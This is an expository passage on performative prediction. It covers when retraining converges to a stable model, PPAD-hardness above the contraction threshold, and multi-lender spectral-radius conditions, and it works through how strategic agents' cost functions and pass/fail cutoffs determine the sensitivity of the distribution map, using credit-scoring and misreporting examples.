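All the bounded examples above have a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one must exist whenever Θ is closed and bounded, the loss is convex in θ and jointly continuous in the data and θ, and D is ε-sensitive for some finite ε. If the loss is strongly convex, G is a continuous function from Θ to itself, so Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point. If the loss is only convex, several models may tie for the lowest loss, as in the first counterexample, so the proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps whose values are convex sets.

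The size of ε does not matter, because the argument only requires D to make the expected loss vary continuously. If the loss is bounded, a distribution map that is continuous but not Lipschitz would also suffice.

A stable model may not exist if the set of models is unbounded or the loss is not convex in θ. For example, there is none when θ can be any real number and the outcome is 1 + θ. There is also none for the loss yθ − θ² on [−1, 1] with outcome εθ. This loss is concave in θ, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. Retraining gives −1 if the deployed model is positive and 1 if it is negative. If the deployed model is 0, both endpoints have a lower loss.

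With one parameter, the lender can find a stable model by bisection. For the refit rule 1 − 2θ on [−5, 5], deploying the midpoint 0 gives a refit of 1. Since G(0) is above 0 and G(5) can't be above 5, the graph of G must cross the diagonal at a stable model between 0 and 5. The lender next deploys 2.5, gets a refit of −4, and keeps the interval from 0 to 2.5. Ten deployments narrow the interval to less than 0.01. This works for any finite ρ, although the lender has to deploy midpoints instead of the refitted models.

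With more parameters, a refit gives a similar clue only if ρ is at most 1. Suppose the lender deploys m and θ* is stable. Then

‖G(m) − θ*‖ = ‖G(m) − G(θ*)‖ ≤ ‖m − θ*‖,

so θ* is at least as close to the refit as to m. It must lie on the refit's side of the plane halfway between them, and the lender can discard everything on the other side. The ellipsoid method, a standard optimisation algorithm, turns such cuts into a search whose running time grows polynomially with the number of parameters and the number of digits of accuracy. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that the time doesn't depend on how close ρ is to 1, whereas plain retraining can become ever slower as ρ approaches 1.

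When the Lipschitz constant of the retraining map is above 1, retraining can move the model away from the stable one. Suppose θ can be any real number and deploying θ makes the outcome 1 + 2θ. If we deploy θ = 0, retraining gives θ = 1, but the stable model is θ = −1.

### What PPAD-hardness means

Anagnostides and colleagues ask whether a cleverer method could still find a stable model efficiently when ρ is above 1. Their answer uses the complexity class PPAD, a family of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines PPAD through a problem called End-of-Line. A short program describes a directed graph with exponentially many nodes, each with at most one edge in and one edge out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. Another end must exist because a path through finitely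 many nodes has to stop, but following the path node by node could take exponentially long.

*The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) uses an equivalent definition that is closer to retraining, in which the basic problem is to find a fixed point of a continuous, piecewise linear function from the cube [0, 1]^n to itself. G is such a function if the lender uses squared loss, the parameters lie in a cube, and the outcome depends linearly on the model. Each coordinate of the refit is then a linear function of the deployed model, cut off at 0 and 1.

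A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria in general games. Nobody knows such an algorithm for Nash equilibria, but nobody has proved that none exists. In October 2026, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Melissourgos, 2026) still stated a result of this kind with the proviso "unless PPAD = P".

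### Hardness just above the threshold

Computers find approximate solutions, so the result needs a measure of error. Call a model *δ-stable* if the gradient of its expected loss, on the data it causes, predicts a fall of at most δ for a move to any other point of Θ. With a convex loss, no other model can then beat it by more than δ on those data. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a δ-stable model is PPAD-hard even when

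ρ ≤ 1 + δ/0.0147,

the loss is ½‖z − θ‖², the outcome is a linear function of θ plus a constant, and Θ is the cube [0, 1]^d. For δ = 0.001 this puts hard problems at ρ ≤ 1.068.

The proof is short. It starts from a problem already known to be PPAD-hard: given a matrix A and a vector b, find a point θ in the cube with

(φ − θ)·(Aθ + b) ≥ −0.0147 for every φ in the cube.

The absolute values in each row and column of A add up to at most 1, so A never lengthens a vector. Let the outcome be z = θ − s(Aθ + b), with s = δ/0.0147. The gradient of the loss at θ, on the data θ causes, is θ − z = s(Aθ + b). A δ-stable model θ therefore satisfies s(φ − θ)·(Aθ + b) ≥ −δ. Dividing by s gives (φ − θ)·(Aθ + b) ≥ −0.0147, so θ solves the original problem. The outcome changes at most 1 + s times as fast as θ, which gives the bound on ρ.

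Damping helps explain why the hardness begins so close to 1. If a map stretches distances by at most K, damping it by λ gives a map with the same fixed points that stretches them by at most 1 + λ(K − 1). With K = 2 and λ = 0.01, the constant drops from 2 to 1.01. But the damped map also moves every model only a hundredth as far, so the error tolerance must be a hundred times smaller. A hard problem at ρ = 2 thus becomes an equally hard one at ρ = 1.01 with this stricter tolerance.

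Unless PPAD = P, the hard affine problems must also contain some direction in which the outcome moves at least one for one with the model. Otherwise the condition with c below 1 would hold and standard methods would solve them. A reinforcing response pushed a single parameter to an end of its interval, but when there are many parameters, the end each is pushed to can depend on the values of the others. Finding a consistent combination then resembles finding an equilibrium of a game with many players.

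### How many refits any method needs

A second result, which doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, covers methods that learn about the population only by choosing a model and seeing its refit. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, in the worst case, every such method needs a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This holds for a fixed error tolerance and for ρ only slightly above 1. The proof applies a 1989 lower bound by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis on finding fixed points of a Lipschitz map T. Setting G(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ) with a small λ brings ρ close to 1, and each refit then provides exactly as much information as one evaluation of T.

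The two results describe different difficulties. When the average outcome is a linear function of the model plus a constant, a lender who sees outcomes without sampling error could work out the whole response from d + 1 well-chosen deployments, so the remaining difficulty is computational. The lower bound on refits uses more irregular responses, which a lender can't reconstruct from a few deployments.

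Both results concern finding a single stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids these results by letting the lender choose at random among retrained models. This random choice satisfies a weaker notion of stability.

### The tractable band above 1

The problem remains tractable when ρ is only slightly above 1. The cuts used by the ellipsoid method are then only slightly wrong, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that a related method still finds a δ-stable model if ρ is at most 1 plus a constant times δ⁴. Its running time grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so extra digits of accuracy require little more computation, but for δ = 0.1 the range of ρ above 1 that it covers has a width of the order of 0.0001.

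*Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations* (Diakonikolas, 2025) gives a slower algorithm that covers a wider band of ρ above 1. It finds a model within δ of its own refit for ρ up to 1 + δ/D, where D is the diameter of Θ, in time polynomial in 1/δ. The band's width is proportional to δ, as is the distance above 1 at which PPAD-hardness begins, so unless PPAD = P, only the factor multiplying δ in the width can be improved. It is not known whether an algorithm can cover this band in time that grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

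### What this implies for one deployment

PPAD-hardness is about how the effort of solving a family of problems grows with their size, so it does not establish that any particular lender's stable model is hard to find. A lender whose model has two parameters could search a grid. If ρ = 2 and the parameters lie in the unit square, about 45,000 grid points are enough to find a model within 0.01 of its refit. That is far too many models to deploy on real applicants, but they are easy to test if the lender has a good simulation of how applicants respond. With ten parameters, the same method needs about 6 × 10^26 points. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness even in two dimensions, for essentially any convex Θ, but only when the permitted error is exponentially small.

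The hard problems are also artificial, since the agents' responses in them encode other hard problems. In the credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, with 18,357 applicants and three features that applicants could manipulate, retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. Only the smallest value they tried, 0.01, met the condition ε < γ/β. Gradient descent also converged for small ε, although no value they tried met the stricter condition under which they had proved it converges. This is only one simulation, and its response is very regular, but it suggests that the worst case doesn't predict typical behavior well.

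It is an open question whether a stable classifier is hard to find when applicants respond strategically. Anagnostides and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness only for a variant in which the decision-maker also controls how difficult or expensive each change of features is, for instance through audits and fines. They suspect that the ordinary version may be easier. They also show that even a local optimum can be hard to find, so optimising instead of looking for stability doesn't avoid the difficulty in general. In their setting, a classifier is locally optimal if no change to its decision on a single type of applicant would improve its accuracy after applicants respond.

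Unless PPAD = P, no efficient method finds a stable model for every Lipschitz response in high dimension, so a guarantee above the threshold has to use more than ε, β and γ. Damping would work if the response were known to oppose the model, and bisection would work if the model had a single parameter. Another option is to retrain on older data as well as the latest, which Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) use to loosen the convergence condition in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*.

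### Several learners

If several lenders share a pool of applicants, each lender's model also changes the data on which its competitors retrain. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues proved in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) that joint retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if a single number summarising all the feedback is below 1. At such an equilibrium, each lender's model is the best one for that lender on the data that all the models jointly produce.

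Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replace that number with a matrix. Let a_ij bound how fast lender i's expected gradient changes with lender j's model, and let μ_i be the curvature of lender i's expected loss. The matrix Γ has the entries

Γ_ij = a_ij/μ_i,

so Γ_ij bounds how far lender i's refit moves when lender j's model moves by 1. The bound follows from the same argument as in the single-lender case. Now compare two runs of joint retraining on identical populations, and list the distance between each lender's two models in a vector d_t. Then d_{t+1} ≤ Γd_t in every entry, and after t rounds d_t ≤ Γ^t d_0. The powers of Γ go to zero exactly when its *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. In that case the lenders converge geometrically to a unique stable equilibrium. With one lender, Γ is the single number a₁₁/μ₁, which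 is at most ρ.

Suppose a change in lender B's model moves lender A's refit 1.5 times as much, a change in A's model moves B's refit 0.4 times as much, and neither lender affects its own data. A change in B's model then returns to B, through A, multiplied by 1.5 · 0.4 = 0.6. The spectral radius is √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so retraining converges. With squared losses and outcomes that respond linearly, the condition of Narang and colleagues uses the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 1.55 here and too large to guarantee convergence. The two measures differ much more if 100 lenders form a ring in which each affects only the next, with strength 0.9. The spectral radius is then 0.9, and the square root of the sum of squares is 9.

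Even when the spectral radius is below 1, the gap between two runs can grow in a single round. In the two-lender example, if the runs differ by 1 in B's model and not at all in A's, they differ by 1.5 in A's model after one round and by 0.6 in B's after two.

Γ also contains only the sizes of the responses, so, like ρ, it can't distinguish reinforcing feedback from opposing feedback. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore write that a spectral radius of 1 or more "alone does not diagnose instability", and they suggest damped retraining as a remedy. Γ would also be difficult to estimate, because each entry describes how one lender's gradient would change if another lender had deployed something else.

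For exact retraining, the threshold is sharp in the same sense as for one lender. If every lender uses squared loss and the outcomes are b + Γw, where w lists the lenders' models, retraining diverges from almost every start once the spectral radius exceeds 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro aim for a stronger result that covers every learning rule. They construct noisy systems with spectral radius 1 + s in which a hidden sign determines which of two distant equilibria is the true one. Any rule's expected excess loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, for up to about 1/(2s) rounds.

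This lower bound is only weak evidence for a threshold. For s = 0.01 it covers only 50 rounds, and the noise has a standard deviation 28 times the size of the hidden signal. The same calculation works for a spectral radius of 1 − s, because the two equilibria are just as far apart and the noise hides the sign for just as long. So the bound shows that noisy feedback is hard to learn from just above or just below the threshold. The convergence theorem for spectral radii below 1 avoids this difficulty by assuming that every lender refits on exact distributions.

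## Which costs of changing features give a Lipschitz response

So far we have taken ε as given, but when the data change because agents adjust their features, ε depends on what an adjustment gains them and what it costs. An applicant who can lower a predicted default risk by closing credit lines will do so until closing another would cost more than it gains. If the cost rises steeply enough, a small change in the model only slightly changes how many lines the applicant closes. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) notes that ε is larger when features are easier to manipulate.

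This reasoning applies to benefits that vary smoothly with the features, such as an interest rate that falls as the credit score improves. A pass/fail decision makes the benefit jump at the cutoff. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) regard this difficulty as specific to classification.

### Strongly convex costs

Take an agent with true features x who can present any features w in a closed, convex set. Presenting w under the model θ brings a benefit b(w; θ) and costs c(w; x). The agent's best response r(θ) is the w that maximises benefit minus cost. Three assumptions make it Lipschitz:

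- b is concave in w.
- The marginal benefit, which is the gradient of b with respect to w, changes at most L times as fast as θ.
- c is m-strongly convex in w, for some m > 0.

Then

‖r(θ) − r(θ′)‖ ≤ (L/m)‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

To prove this, let N(w; θ) = c(w; x) − b(w; θ) be the agent's net cost. It is m-strongly convex in w, so moving away from its minimiser raises it by at least m/2 times the squared distance. Write r for r(θ) and r′ for r(θ′). Then

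N(r′; θ) ≥ N(r; θ) + (m/2)‖r − r′‖²,

N(r; θ′) ≥ N(r′; θ′) + (m/2)‖r − r′‖².

When we add these, c(r; x) and c(r′; x) appear once on each side and cancel. This leaves

m‖r − r′‖² ≤ [b(r; θ) − b(r; θ′)] − [b(r′; θ) − b(r′; θ′)].

The right-hand side is the change in the function b(w; θ) − b(w; θ′) as w goes from r′ to r. By the second assumption, the slope of this function is at most L‖θ − θ′‖, so the change is at most L‖θ − θ′‖ · ‖r − r′‖. Dividing by m‖r − r′‖ gives the bound. The cost function need not be differentiable. *Optimization with First-Order Surrogate Functions* (2013) proves essentially the same bound in a general lemma about minimisers that depend on a parameter.

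The step from one agent to the whole population is short. Match every agent's features under θ with the same agent's features under θ′. This is a transport plan from D(θ) to D(θ′). If the agents' outcomes stay the same, no agent moves further than (L/m)‖θ − θ′‖, and so

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ (L/m)‖θ − θ′‖.

The distribution map is therefore ε-sensitive with ε = L/m, and by the contraction theorem retraining converges if Lβ/(mγ) is below 1.

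When agents have different costs, the average of L/m is a Lipschitz constant for the distribution map in W1, because the transport plan averages over agents. If L = 1, a tenth of the agents have m = 0.1 and the rest have m = 10, the average is 1.09, although the most responsive agents have a constant of 10. Mahrous and Di Pietro give a similar rule that uses the largest constant of any agent, but they measure sensitivity in total variation, where the rule fails in general. For example, if every applicant's declared income changes from 30 to 30.001, W1 is only 0.001, but total variation is 1, its largest possible value.

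### When the benefit is not concave or the options move

The proof uses concavity only to make the net cost strongly convex. If the benefit curves upwards by at most k, where k < m, the net cost is still strongly convex with constant m − k, and the bound becomes L/(m − k). An agent with m = 1 and k = 0.9 can respond ten times as strongly as one with m = 1 and k = 0. Once k exceeds m, a best response can jump from one part of the feature space to another.

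The proof also assumes that θ doesn't change which features an agent can present. Suppose a lender audits declared incomes and tolerates a squared discrepancy of up to θ. An applicant who would like to overstate by 1 then overstates by √θ when θ is below 1. Like the earlier cube root, this response is not Lipschitz near zero, however strongly convex the cost is. Here the set of permitted shifts grows like √θ, but *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) notes that solutions can be Hölder continuous but not Lipschitz even when the feasible set changes in a Lipschitz way.

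### Quadratic costs

Suppose applicants want a low predicted risk, so that b(w; θ) = −θ·w, and changing their features costs ‖w − x‖²/(2ε). The marginal benefit is −θ, so L = 1. The cost has curvature 1/ε, so m = 1/ε and the bound L/m is just ε. Setting marginal benefit equal to marginal cost gives

w = x − εθ.

Every applicant shifts by the same vector, so W1 equals ε‖θ − θ′‖ and the bound is exact. Mahrous and Di Pietro work out a similar case, in which agents choose w to maximize their score θ·w minus the cost c‖w − x‖². Each agent shifts by θ/(2c), so doubling c halves the response. The response is smooth because the agents' benefit is the score itself, even though the classifier is pass/fail.

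The cost of changing one feature may depend on changes in another. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) allows costs of the form ½‖As‖², where s is the shift and A is an invertible matrix. An agent who wants a high score then shifts by (AᵀA)⁻¹θ. The Lipschitz constant is 1/m, where m is the cost's smallest curvature in any direction. If the cost of moving debt from one card to another has a curvature of 0.01, the constant is 100, however high the cost of all other changes. If the move has no cost, A is no longer invertible, and an agent facing a model that rewards the move has no finite best response, because moving more debt always raises the score.

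Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, cites strategic classification with quadratic costs as a prominent example of an ε-sensitive map. The map is also a *location family*, a stronger property than ε-sensitivity, because the model only translates a fixed base distribution. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that for such maps the performative risk is strongly convex if ε < γ/(2β) and the loss is convex in the data. A lender could then look for the optimal model, rather than a stable one, by descending the performative risk directly.

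### The credit-scoring simulation

The credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues uses this quadratic response. It has 18,357 applicants from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted, and 10 features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Applicants could change only the three strategic features, not others such as age: the utilisation of credit lines, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. With ε = 1, a weight of 0.5 on open credit lines makes every applicant lower that feature by half a standard deviation.

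The lender fitted a logistic regression with the penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖², where γ = 1000/18,357 ≈ 0.054. Outcomes stayed fixed, so closing a credit line improved an applicant's score without making repayment more likely. The dataset served as the whole population, so there was no sampling error.

Applicants also started each round from their original features. The simulator's code, in the software package WhyNot, has an option that lets them start from their latest features instead. With that option, the strategic features would move by another −εθ every round even if the lender kept the same θ. The data would then depend on earlier rounds as well as the current θ, so no distribution map of the form D(θ) would exist.

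In a smaller version with two features, both strategic, retraining reached a stable model close to the optimum when ε was small and oscillated when ε was large.

Perdomo and colleagues use a β of at least 2, so the condition ε < γ/β requires ε to be below about 0.027. Only their smallest value, 0.01, met it. Retraining converged at some larger values without a guarantee.

Their value of 2 is too low for some applicants. Moving an applicant's features also changes the predicted probability of default, which can add up to ‖x‖‖θ‖/4 to the rate at which the gradient changes. Retraining is still a contraction at ε = 0.01, because all applicants shift by the same vector and only the average rate matters. With ten standardised features, the average of ‖x‖ is at most √10 ≈ 3.2. The penalty keeps ‖θ‖ below about 5.05 in every refitted model, since a model with a larger ‖θ‖ would do worse than predicting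 50% for everybody. These limits put the average rate below 5.1 and ρ below 0.94.

A lender should also be able to undo a common shift easily. If the model had an unpenalized intercept, a refit could offset the shift entirely by changing it. The feature weights would then stay the same from the first refit onwards, whatever the value of ε. The loss that Perdomo and colleagues state has no such intercept.

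### Other powers of the shift

Quadratic cost is convenient, but nothing guarantees that real costs are quadratic. Dong and colleagues consider a learner, such as the operator of a spam filter, who sees only manipulated features and knows neither the agents' true features nor their costs. They allow any cost of the form ‖s‖^r/r with r > 1. With the Euclidean norm, an agent then shifts in the direction of θ by a distance of

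‖θ‖^(1/(r−1)).

This is linear in θ only for r = 2. For r = 4 it is a cube root, which is not Lipschitz at 0, and for r = 3/2 it is a square, whose slope grows without bound.

Their main result holds for all these powers. If only the spammers manipulate, the filter's logistic loss after manipulation is a convex function of θ, because a spammer's manipulated score, θ·x + ‖θ‖^(r/(r−1)), is convex in θ, and the loss on spam is convex and increasing in the score. So a learner who takes the response into account can face a convex problem even when the response is not Lipschitz. Retraining fits the next model without accounting for the response, and it can behave very differently for different powers.

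The following example shows how. An institution asks agents to report a value, such as their turnover, and sets θ to the mean report. It then charges each agent κθ per unit reported, for some κ > 0. An agent who shifts the report by s pays

κθs + |s|^p/p,

where the first term is the change in the charge and the second is the cost of misreporting. If θ is positive, agents save money by under-reporting. For p > 1, the best shift is

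s(θ) = −(κθ)^(1/(p−1)) for θ ≥ 0,

with the same size and the opposite sign for −θ. If the true values have mean μ, retraining sets

G(θ) = μ + s(θ).

All agents shift by the same amount, so W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) = |s(θ) − s(θ′)|. The institution in effect minimises the loss ½(z − θ)², for which β = γ = 1, so ρ is the Lipschitz constant of s. The spread of the true values does not affect ρ. Anagnostides and colleagues use the same structure for their hard problems, and their hardness result also holds for any distribution with the required mean.

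The marginal benefit of a higher report is −κθ, so L = κ for every p. Only the curvature of the cost, (p − 1)|s|^(p−2), changes with p. It is constant for p = 2. For p > 2 it falls to zero at s = 0, and for 1 < p < 2 it falls towards zero as |s| grows.

With p = 2, agents shift by −κθ and m = 1, so ρ = κ. The stable model is μ/(1 + κ), and retraining converges to it from any starting point if κ < 1. For example, with μ = 1 and a starting model of 0, κ = 0.5 gives the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, and so on, which approaches 2/3. With the same μ and starting model, κ = 1 makes the models alternate between 1 and 0.

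### A response that is too steep at one point

With p = 4, the first small shift costs almost nothing. A shift of 0.1 costs 0.000025, compared with 0.005 under quadratic cost. Agents therefore react strongly even to a tiny charge, and their response is a cube root:

G(θ) = μ − (κθ)^(1/3).

The distribution map is continuous, and even Hölder continuous with exponent 1/3, but its slope is infinite at θ = 0.

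Suppose first that μ = 0. Then 0 is a stable model, but retraining never reaches it from any other start. Each round changes the sign of θ and replaces |θ|/√κ with its cube root. Repeated cube roots bring any positive number to 1, so the models approach a cycle between √κ and −√κ. With κ = 0.01 and a start at 0.000001, they are approximately

−0.0022, 0.028, −0.065, 0.087, −0.095,

and they tend to ±0.1. This happens for every positive κ. Making the charge smaller narrows the cycle without removing it.

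Let μ = 1 and keep κ = 0.01. The stable model is 0.8, because (0.01 · 0.8)^(1/3) = 0.2. The slope of G there is only about −0.08. Retraining from 0 gives 1, 0.785, 0.801 and 0.7999, and it converges to 0.8 from every start. The map is as steep at 0 as before, but retraining soon moves the models away from 0 and keeps them away.

In this second case, the contraction theorem applies if the institution restricts θ to a range that excludes 0. Between 0.5 and 1, the response has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.11, and every refit that starts in that range stays in it. With μ = 0, no such restriction helps, because the only stable model is at the point where the slope is infinite.

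Retraining converges from nearby starts when μ is above about 0.77√κ, because the slope at the stable model is then less than 1 in absolute value. It converges from every start only when μ is above about 1.09√κ. Between these thresholds, the outcome can depend on the start. With κ = 0.01, the thresholds are 0.077 and 0.109. If μ = 0.1, an institution that starts at 0.05 converges to 0.032, while one that starts at 0.2 ends up alternating between about 0.154 and −0.015.

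Adding a quadratic term to the cost makes the response Lipschitz again. If the cost of misreporting is s⁴/4 + (m/2)s², it is m-strongly convex and ρ = κ/m. But a finite ρ does not guarantee that retraining converges. With μ = 0, retraining converges to 0 if m is at least κ, and otherwise it approaches a cycle between √(κ − m) and −√(κ − m). With κ = 0.01 and m = 0.001, the cycle is ±0.095, only slightly narrower than the ±0.1 cycle without the quadratic term.

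### A response that keeps getting steeper

With p = 3/2, the difficulty arises when |θ| is large. Small shifts have a relatively high cost, but the marginal cost grows only as the square root of the shift. Agents shift by −κ²θ² when θ is positive and by κ²θ² when θ is negative. The slope of this response has magnitude 2κ²|θ|, which is zero at θ = 0 and grows without limit as |θ| increases.

Let μ = 0 and κ = 1. Each round squares the size of θ and reverses its sign. Starting from 0.9, retraining gives −0.81, 0.656, −0.430, 0.185 and converges to 0. Starting from 1.1, it gives −1.21, 1.46, −2.14, 4.59 and diverges. From exactly 1, it alternates between −1 and 1.

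The cube-root response has no finite Lipschitz constant on any interval that contains 0. The squared response is *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that it has a finite constant on every bounded interval, but it has none on the whole line. An institution that knows θ will stay between −R and R can use the constant 2κ²R, and the theorem guarantees convergence if this is below 1. With κ = 1 that requires R < ½, although retraining converges from every start between −1 and 1.

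### Costs proportional to the shift

With p = 1, each unit of misreporting costs the same. Dong and colleagues show that agents with such costs don't misreport when the incentive is weak, and have no finite best response when it is strong enough. To keep the response finite, suppose that agents can shift their reports by at most 1, and let κ = 1 and μ = 1.5.

For θ between 0 and 1, under-reporting costs more than it saves, so everyone reports truthfully and the mean is 1.5. For θ above 1, everyone under-reports by 1 and the mean is 0.5. An institution that starts at 0 therefore deploys 1.5, then 0.5, and keeps alternating between the two. The distribution map jumps by 1 in W1 at θ = 1, no matter how smooth the distribution of true values is.

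A stable model could exist only at θ = 1, where the response jumps. There, the benefit of under-reporting equals its cost, so all agents are indifferent. The mean report equals 1 only if the average shift is −½. If indifferent agents either tell the truth or shift by a full unit, exactly half of them must shift. Their incentives would not produce that split, and even if it occurred, retraining would stay at 1 only if the institution had started there.

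This jump depends on all agents having the same cost. Suppose instead that misreporting costs a|s|, where a differs between agents and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. An agent now switches when θ passes a, so for θ between 0 and 2 a share θ/2 of the agents under-report, and

G(θ) = 1.5 − θ/2.

No agent's cost is strongly convex, and each agent's response still jumps. But the agents jump at different values of θ, so changing θ by δ moves only δ/2 of the probability mass, by a distance of 1. The distribution map is therefore Lipschitz on this range, with ε = ½. Starting from 0, retraining gives 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and so on, and converges to 1.

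## How pass/fail cutoffs can make the map non-Lipschitz or discontinuous

The Lipschitz bound for smooth benefits requires the benefit to be concave in the features, and the benefit from a pass/fail decision is not. A lender that approves every applicant with a credit score of at least 60 gives no reward for moving from 40 to 50 and the full reward for moving from 59 to 60. As the cutoff rises, the response of an applicant below it jumps at some point, no matter how strongly convex the cost of changing features is. The distribution map can still be Lipschitz, because a small change in the cutoff may make only a few applicants' responses jump. Whether the map is Lipschitz depends on the applicants' initial scores and the cost of changing them.

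### The best response to a cutoff

Suppose an agent has a single true feature x, and the lender accepts every presented feature w ≥ θ. Acceptance is worth 1 to the agent. The cost c(x, w) is continuous, is zero when w = x, and rises as x and w move apart.

An agent with x ≥ θ already passes and stays at x. An agent with x < θ gains nothing from a move that ends below θ, and any point above θ costs more to reach than θ itself. The only sensible move is therefore to θ exactly, and the agent makes it if c(x, θ) is at most 1. (At a cost of exactly 1 the agent is indifferent, and we can assume that it moves.)

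With several features, agents still either stay put or move exactly to the boundary of the accepted region. If an agent moved to a point strictly inside that region, the straight line from its true features to that point would cross the boundary. The lender would also accept the crossing point, which costs less to reach.

Jagadeesan and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that if the true features have a continuous distribution and a positive share of agents move, D(θ) can't be a continuous distribution. The boundary carries no probability at first, but all the agents who move land on it, so it then carries positive probability. With one feature, D(θ) has an atom at θ and an empty region just below it, since everyone close enough to reach the cutoff has moved there.

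Real scores often don't bunch at cutoffs. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a 2003 dataset of FICO credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required 620 for prime-rate loans, yet the distribution appears continuous and covers the whole range. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews, but Anderson and Magruder found no significant jump in the density of restaurants at the rounding thresholds. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did bunch just above the passing marks, because teachers adjusted them while grading. The bunching disappeared after grading reforms in 2012.

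The credit example is weak evidence because lenders use different cutoffs and may look at more than the score, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge. The exam example suggests that the predicted pattern appears when manipulators know the rule and control the score exactly.

Two common variations of the model remove only part of the pattern. If agents maximise benefit minus cost only approximately, some overshoot and the atom spreads out above θ, but the region below θ stays empty because nobody stops just short of it. If agents have different costs, all agents who move still land on θ, so the atom stays. Jagadeesan and colleagues say that the region below θ also stays empty in this case, but this is true only if every agent is willing to move at least some minimum distance. If the distances that agents will move range down to zero, a few agents remain at every point below θ.

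### A jump in the distribution without a jump in the map

Like the moving point mass in the earlier straight-line example, an atom that slides along with the cutoff need not make the map jump.

Let the cost be |w − x|/Δ. The cost of a move of length Δ then equals the value of acceptance, so Δ is the agents' *reach*, and everyone between θ − Δ and θ moves to θ. Suppose the true features have a uniform density q, so that an interval of length r contains a share qr of the agents. Then a share qΔ of the population moves.

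Now raise the cutoff from θ to θ + δ, with δ at most Δ. This affects agents in three ranges:

- Agents between θ − Δ and θ − Δ + δ can no longer reach the cutoff. They stay at their true features instead of moving to θ. Their share is qδ, and their two positions are Δ − δ/2 apart on average.
- Agents between θ − Δ + δ and θ move to θ + δ instead of θ. Their share is q(Δ − δ), and their positions are δ apart.
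- Agents between θ and θ + δ used to pass without moving and now have to move up to θ + δ. Their share is qδ, and their positions are δ/2 apart on average.

Matching each agent under the old cutoff with the same agent under the new one gives a transport plan, whose cost is

qδ(Δ − δ/2) + q(Δ − δ)δ + qδ · δ/2 = qδ(2Δ − δ).

So W1 is at most this large. For the lower bound, use the test function f(x) = |x − θ|, which is 1-Lipschitz. In each of the three ranges, an agent's distance from the old cutoff θ rises by exactly the distance between its two positions. The mean of f therefore rises by the same total, and

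W1(D(θ), D(θ + δ)) = qδ(2Δ − δ).

Dividing by δ gives q(2Δ − δ), which approaches 2qΔ as δ goes to zero and never exceeds it. For δ above Δ, the same calculation gives qΔ² before dividing, which is less than qΔδ. The map is therefore Lipschitz with constant 2qΔ, twice the share of agents who move. If the density varies but never exceeds q, 2qΔ is still an upper bound on the constant.

For example, suppose true credit scores are uniform between 0 and 100 and applicants have a reach of 5 points. Then 5% of applicants move, and ε is 0.1. Raising the cutoff from 60 to 61 shifts the distribution by 0.09 in W1. The 1% of applicants with true scores between 55 and 56 give up, which accounts for 0.045. Another 0.04 comes from the 4% between 56 and 60 who move a point further, and 0.005 from the 1% between 60 and 61 who now have to move.

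Mahrous and Di Pietro's rule doesn't apply here because it uses each agent's Lipschitz constant, and applicants below the cutoff have none. For example, an applicant with a true score of 55 presents 60 when the cutoff is 60 but 55 when it is 60.01. The distribution map is still Lipschitz because applicants with different true scores give up at different cutoffs.

The shape of the cost curve doesn't matter here either. A cost of (|w − x|/Δ)^p has the same reach Δ for every p > 0, so agents respond identically and the map has the same Lipschitz constant. Under smooth benefits, the curvature of the cost did determine ε.

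Some of this change in W1 may not affect the next model. Suppose the lender sets each new cutoff to the average presented score. When the cutoff rises, the applicants who give up lower the average by exactly as much as the others raise it. Every cutoff between 5 and 100 therefore produces the same average, 50.125, and retraining settles after one round. If the lender instead minimises classification errors, retraining can cycle even though the map is Lipschitz, because that loss is not convex.

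### Many agents with the same true feature

Suppose a share m of the agents have the same true feature x₀. They all reach the cutoff as long as it is at most x₀ + Δ. Once it passes that point, they all give up and stay at x₀, so a share m of the probability moves a distance of Δ and the map jumps by mΔ in W1. The map doesn't jump when the cutoff passes x₀, because the agents at first move only a tiny distance to reach it.

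If 3% of applicants have no credit history and the lender gives them all a score of 40, then with a reach of 5 the distribution jumps by 0.15 in W1 as the cutoff passes 45. In the uniform population above, raising the cutoff by a full point moved the distribution by only 0.09.

A finite dataset consists entirely of atoms. With n agents at different points, each has mass 1/n, so the map jumps by Δ/n every time another agent gives up. Strictly speaking, then, no finite population with a common reach has a Lipschitz map, provided the cutoffs range widely enough for somebody to give up. But the jumps are small. If the agents are evenly spaced, an interval of length r contains at most a share qr + 1/n of them, and matching each agent with itself gives

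W1(D(θ), D(θ + δ)) ≤ 2qΔδ + 2Δ/n.

For a population as large as the 18,357 applicants in the credit-scoring simulation, with a reach of 5, the extra term is about 0.0005.

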